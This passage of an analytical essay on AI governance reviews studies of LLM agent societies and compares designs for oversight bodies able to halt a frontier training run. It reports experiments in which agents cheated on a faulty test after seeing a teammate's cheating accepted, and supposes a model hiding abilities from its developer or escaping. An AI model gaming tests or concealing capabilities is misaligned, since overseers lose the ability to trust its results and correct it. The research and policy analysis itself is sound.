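Agents also develop their own practices. Törnberg notes that agents in a 2026 evaluation formed shared working conventions that nobody had designed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which conventions arose from local exchanges between agents. Such conventions can be fragile. In one run described in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six agents that never changed their choice overturned a convention held by all 24 agents within 162 interactions.

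An institution is more than a convention, and researchers disagree about how much agents have built. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) concludes that Moltbook's agents spontaneously developed the social institutions of human societies within three to five days. Its evidence includes almost 100,000 mentions of governance, but agents can write about courts without having any. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced community norms, and 97.9 percent of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile.

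Similar behaviour is also weak evidence that agents share a norm. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) point out in *Behavior is Not Enough* that agents may instead act alike because it benefits them or because they imitate each other. The researchers had twelve agents make repeated payments into group funds and privately asked each one what others typically paid and what was acceptable. The answers converged over time, though more on what was typical than on what was acceptable. The experiment used small, older models, and asking the questions raised the payments.

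### Self-reference or unforeseen interaction?

The self-reference thesis requires agents to use criteria that their institution maintains to decide what an outsider's instruction means, so surprising behaviour alone does not support it. Most of the failures above do not meet this requirement. For example, an agent that orders dinner before reading a message has not reinterpreted the message. The coders who ignored missed sepsis cases come a little closer, because they read their own roles narrowly. But developers train agents to follow specifications closely, so this narrow reading probably came from outside the team.

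*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best candidate for self-reference. Agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code could not pass. They were told not to cheat on the test, but they could report the fault. A shared record listed teammates' work as accepted or rejected. Four percent of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94 percent of those who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent.

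This looks somewhat like Hart's rule of recognition, since the agents gave more weight to what the group's record marked as valid than to the written rule. But most agents also copied cheating that the record marked as rejected, so many were probably just imitating a method that worked. The agents also had no say over what counted as accepted. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. An outsider who can write directly into the record is hard to reconcile with operational closure, Luhmann's claim that only law produces law.

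The practice also did not outlast the agents who had picked it up, whereas human courts keep their practices even though every judge eventually leaves. Of the agents that had seen cheating accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39 percent cheated.

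These experiments show unforeseen interaction and at most slight evidence of self-reference. The unforeseen interaction is enough to rule out full design for now, because a designer can set what each agent is able to do but cannot yet predict what a group will do with those abilities. The outcome also depends heavily on whoever trained the model. Agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same cheating being accepted and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

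None of the experiments gave agents lasting authority to interpret and amend their own rules, which is where self-reference would be most likely to appear. Researchers could let a group of agents decide disputes for several months, replace the agents one by one, and then send the newcomers a correction from outside. If the newcomers consistently interpreted the correction according to their predecessors' decisions, contrary to what its author clearly meant, that would be the first good evidence from AI agents for the self-reference thesis. Törnberg could run this experiment at MoltJournal.

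## How should an oversight body for advanced AI be designed?

Legislators cannot wait for experiments like that one, because companies are already training their next models. Some oversight proposals would give a government regulator fixed duties and powers. Others would require companies to write and follow their own safety rules, or would rely on private verifiers licensed by the government.

A halt order is a hard test for any oversight body. Suppose that a month into a training run, tests suggest that the new model is hiding some of its abilities from its developer, and the oversight body orders the run to stop. The company has spent billions of dollars and wants to continue. So does its government, which thinks a foreign rival is close behind. The order has no effect unless someone stops the computers.

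### A regulator with fixed powers

Under a licensing scheme, a company may not train or release certain models without a regulator's approval. The regulator may ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The burden of proof is then on the company.

Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry also recommended taking offshore safety regulation away from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for oil production as well. The government moved it to the Health and Safety Executive.

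Several members of the US Congress have proposed federal oversight of advanced AI. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. A 2025 bill would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). None of these bills has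 become law.

This approach deals well with the problem of incomplete designs, because legislators can specify in a statute who decides and what happens to a company that disobeys. It deals less well with Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations measures how much computing a company used, but a better training method may produce a more dangerous model with less computing. Someone has to keep asking the right questions, and the people best able to do so often work for the companies.

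It also takes the regulator's independence for granted. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president could dismiss two members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, although Congress had forbidden it. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the court left open protection from dismissal only where an agency "exercises no part of the executive power". An order to halt a training run would almost certainly count as executive power.

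In the hard case, the company's engineers would carry out the regulator's order, because disobeying it could ruin the company or send them to prison. But a president who wanted the run to continue could dismiss the head of the regulator before the order went out. Under the Kill Switch Act, the president might not need to dismiss anyone, because the official who decides is a member of the cabinet.

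### Companies that write their own rules

California chose reflexive law, which sets procedures for self-regulation. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

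Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify* as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and gives the state evidence for better rules later. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic backed the law partly because it requires disclosure without prescribing technical methods, though the company would prefer federal rules.

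Oversight is difficult because the company writes the rules and is also the first to interpret them. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had released a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that the group said OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. This is close to what the self-reference thesis predicts, with the added problem that OpenAI had a commercial interest in how the rules were interpreted.

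Employees could correct a self-serving interpretation by reporting it, but California gave many of them little protection. Legislators weakened the bill after tech companies lobbied against it, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, adds that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects. It now covers employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks, so an ordinary engineer who notices a problem may not qualify.

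The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI works in a similar way. The AI Act imposes the duties, and the code describes one way to meet them, though following it doesn't guarantee compliance (Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

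The code also covers a company's internal organisation. Signatories must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these requirements in light of their ordinary wording, their purpose and the surrounding law, and turns them into a checklist. Outsiders can therefore influence how a company understands the roles it creates.

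Compliance in Europe has been uneven. The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Later that month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The AI Office asked some developers about security and outside evaluations. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance.

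Both sets of rules still stand. EU legislators have postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, but not those for general-purpose models (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). In the United States, a presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules can override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither the order nor the statement is a statute. Federal pressure has worked better against bills that had not yet passed. A Utah bill much like SB 53 died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*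 (2026).

None of the duties or penalties in SB 53 lets California halt the run itself. The order would have to come from inside the company, and would come only if the company's framework contained a rule about when to stop. An executive might follow that rule out of conviction or fear of a scandal, but a $1 million penalty would matter little beside a run that cost billions. The company could also revise the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

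One advantage of the European Commission is that neither the company nor the American government can redefine its role. It can keep a model off the European market (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). This might persuade a company that needs European customers, but the company could continue a training run in Texas if it was willing to use the resulting model only outside Europe. The American government could also press the Commission to give way. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google in 2026, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

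### Licensed verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that let its standards fall.

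*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would set up such a system for the largest American developers. Each tier in the table also has the duties of the tiers above it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
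| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The top tier covers roughly five companies. Their verifiers would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. A verifier would send each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not edit it first.

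Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill because it doesn't lock one testing method into law. OpenAI's lobbyists have supported parts of it. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* cites Washington Examiner reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review and thinks outside audits are not enough. Illinois has already passed a simpler law that will require yearly independent audits from 2028 (National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*).

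Competing verifiers could respond to new risks in more ways than one office could, which helps with Ashby's limit on control. The government also would not have to know the best test in advance. But the scheme gives too little weight to the verifiers' own aims. A company chooses its verifier and can replace a strict one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

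The bill addresses this only in part. It bars companies from tying the yearly auditor's pay to the results, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. But a licensed verifier could not be sued if a catastrophe followed its assessment, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so its main reason to be strict would be the risk of losing its licence. The pool of experts is also small. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI, and a third at the California office that receives incident reports.

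Verifiers would also have a lot to interpret, because they must judge whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A model might both speed up cancer research and help someone build a weapon, and the bill doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

In the hard case, the verifier would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary. The verifier could not stop the run itself, but the secretary could suspend it for 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately disobeyed could spend ten years in prison. A company at the bottom of the top tier spends about $9 million a day on AI ($10 billion over three years), so a much richer one might treat the fine as a cost of business, though its engineers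 would still risk prison.

The weak point is the secretary, who belongs to the government that wants the run to continue. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that nothing obliges the secretary to act on a referral. The bill would make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds. The company could challenge an order at a hearing and then in court, but the bill gives nobody a right to challenge a refusal to issue one. The public might not learn of a refusal for months, because the company must publish the verifier's regular reports but not its urgent ones.

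The government could also change the verifier's role beforehand. A new under secretary for AI security would write the licensing rules, and the commerce secretary would appoint that official without Senate confirmation or a fixed term.

Congress may still change the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a Republican president would have to sign the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

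### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Under all three approaches, the halt fails if one person controls the decision and wants the run to continue. Designers have suggested several ways to prevent this, and the evidence for them varies.

The best evidence concerns how auditors are paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this for about half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that broke the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the effect of the central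 pool alone is unknown. Still, legislators could copy the whole arrangement for AI by charging developers a fee, paid into a separate fund, and letting a public body assign the verifiers. The fund would also be harder for a hostile minister to cut than a yearly budget.

Ukraine's experience gives some support to having several independent appointers. Foreign experts there could veto candidates for the anti-corruption court. After *Slaughter*, however, shared appointment would do little to protect American officials with the power to halt a training run, because the president could dismiss them whoever appointed them. Separate bodies with their own powers may offer more protection. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would leave fewer such bodies, because it would bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November outline would let stricter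 state laws remain in force (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

A right to publish helps when readers can act on what they learn. In Olken's study of Indonesian villages, audits worked best where the village head would soon face voters. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found a similar pattern in Brazil, where the federal government chose towns to audit by lottery. Voters punished corrupt mayors more when the results came out before an election, especially in towns with a local radio station. Few voters can judge a report on a training run, so an AI oversight body would need to state its conclusion plainly and say what the company had redacted.

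Good work doesn't protect an oversight body from being abolished, though. In 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, created by presidential order, published a well-regarded investigation of a break-in at Microsoft. The government dissolved the board in January 2025, while it was investigating another attack. *Congress moves at tech pace* contrasts the board with the National Transportation Safety Board, which has investigated crashes under a statute for almost sixty years. A president can still dismiss the members of a body created by statute, but only Congress can repeal the statute.

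The record on scheduled revision is mixed. Constitutions that are easy to amend tend to last longer, but American presidents came to renew emergencies routinely, and the need to renew Guatemala's commission let a president close it by doing nothing. A sensible designer would schedule reviews of the technical rules, but not of whether the body should continue to exist. The reviews should be able to tighten the rules as well as loosen them. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)).

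Giving third parties the power to force a review would help most in the hard case. Private plaintiffs kept Oakland's police under supervision through several changes of president. But American courts seldom make an agency enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision to take no action. Plaintiffs have done better when a statute required an agency to decide something. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the court told the environmental agency to justify its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars on grounds the statute allowed. The agency found the gases harmful in 2009, after a new president took office. A right to force a review can make officials give reasons, but it may not change their minds. A competitor could also abuse it to delay a rival's model, so legislators might reserve it for state attorneys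 general and licensed verifiers.

### Is there time for gradual revision?

All these safeguards, like Popper's piecemeal method, depend on someone having time to notice and correct mistakes. But a training run can finish within months, and a dangerous model might escape or help build its successor before a court had reviewed the case.

Supporters of gradual reform answer that slow rules are a reason to make revision easier. Fathom argues that licensed verifiers can improve their tests without waiting for a new law. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia opposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Congress can also draft quickly. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours in the seven weeks between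 a discussion draft and the bill, but more than four months later the bill was still not law.

A better reply is that legislators can decide in advance whether a run goes ahead while people argue. Under a licensing scheme, a slow regulator delays a run because it cannot start without approval. The FRONTIER Act instead lets a run continue until the commerce secretary acts, so a slow or unwilling secretary lets it finish. Legislators could combine the two by having a verifier's warning automatically pause a run for two weeks, unless the secretary published reasons for letting it continue.

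This would not stop a determined government, which could publish poor reasons on the first day. But the government would have to act openly, and state officials could challenge its reasons in court if the law let them. False alarms would be expensive because a pause leaves costly computers idle. A verifier that depended on the company for its fees would hesitate to raise the alarm, so the automatic pause would work much better if somebody else chose and paid the verifier.
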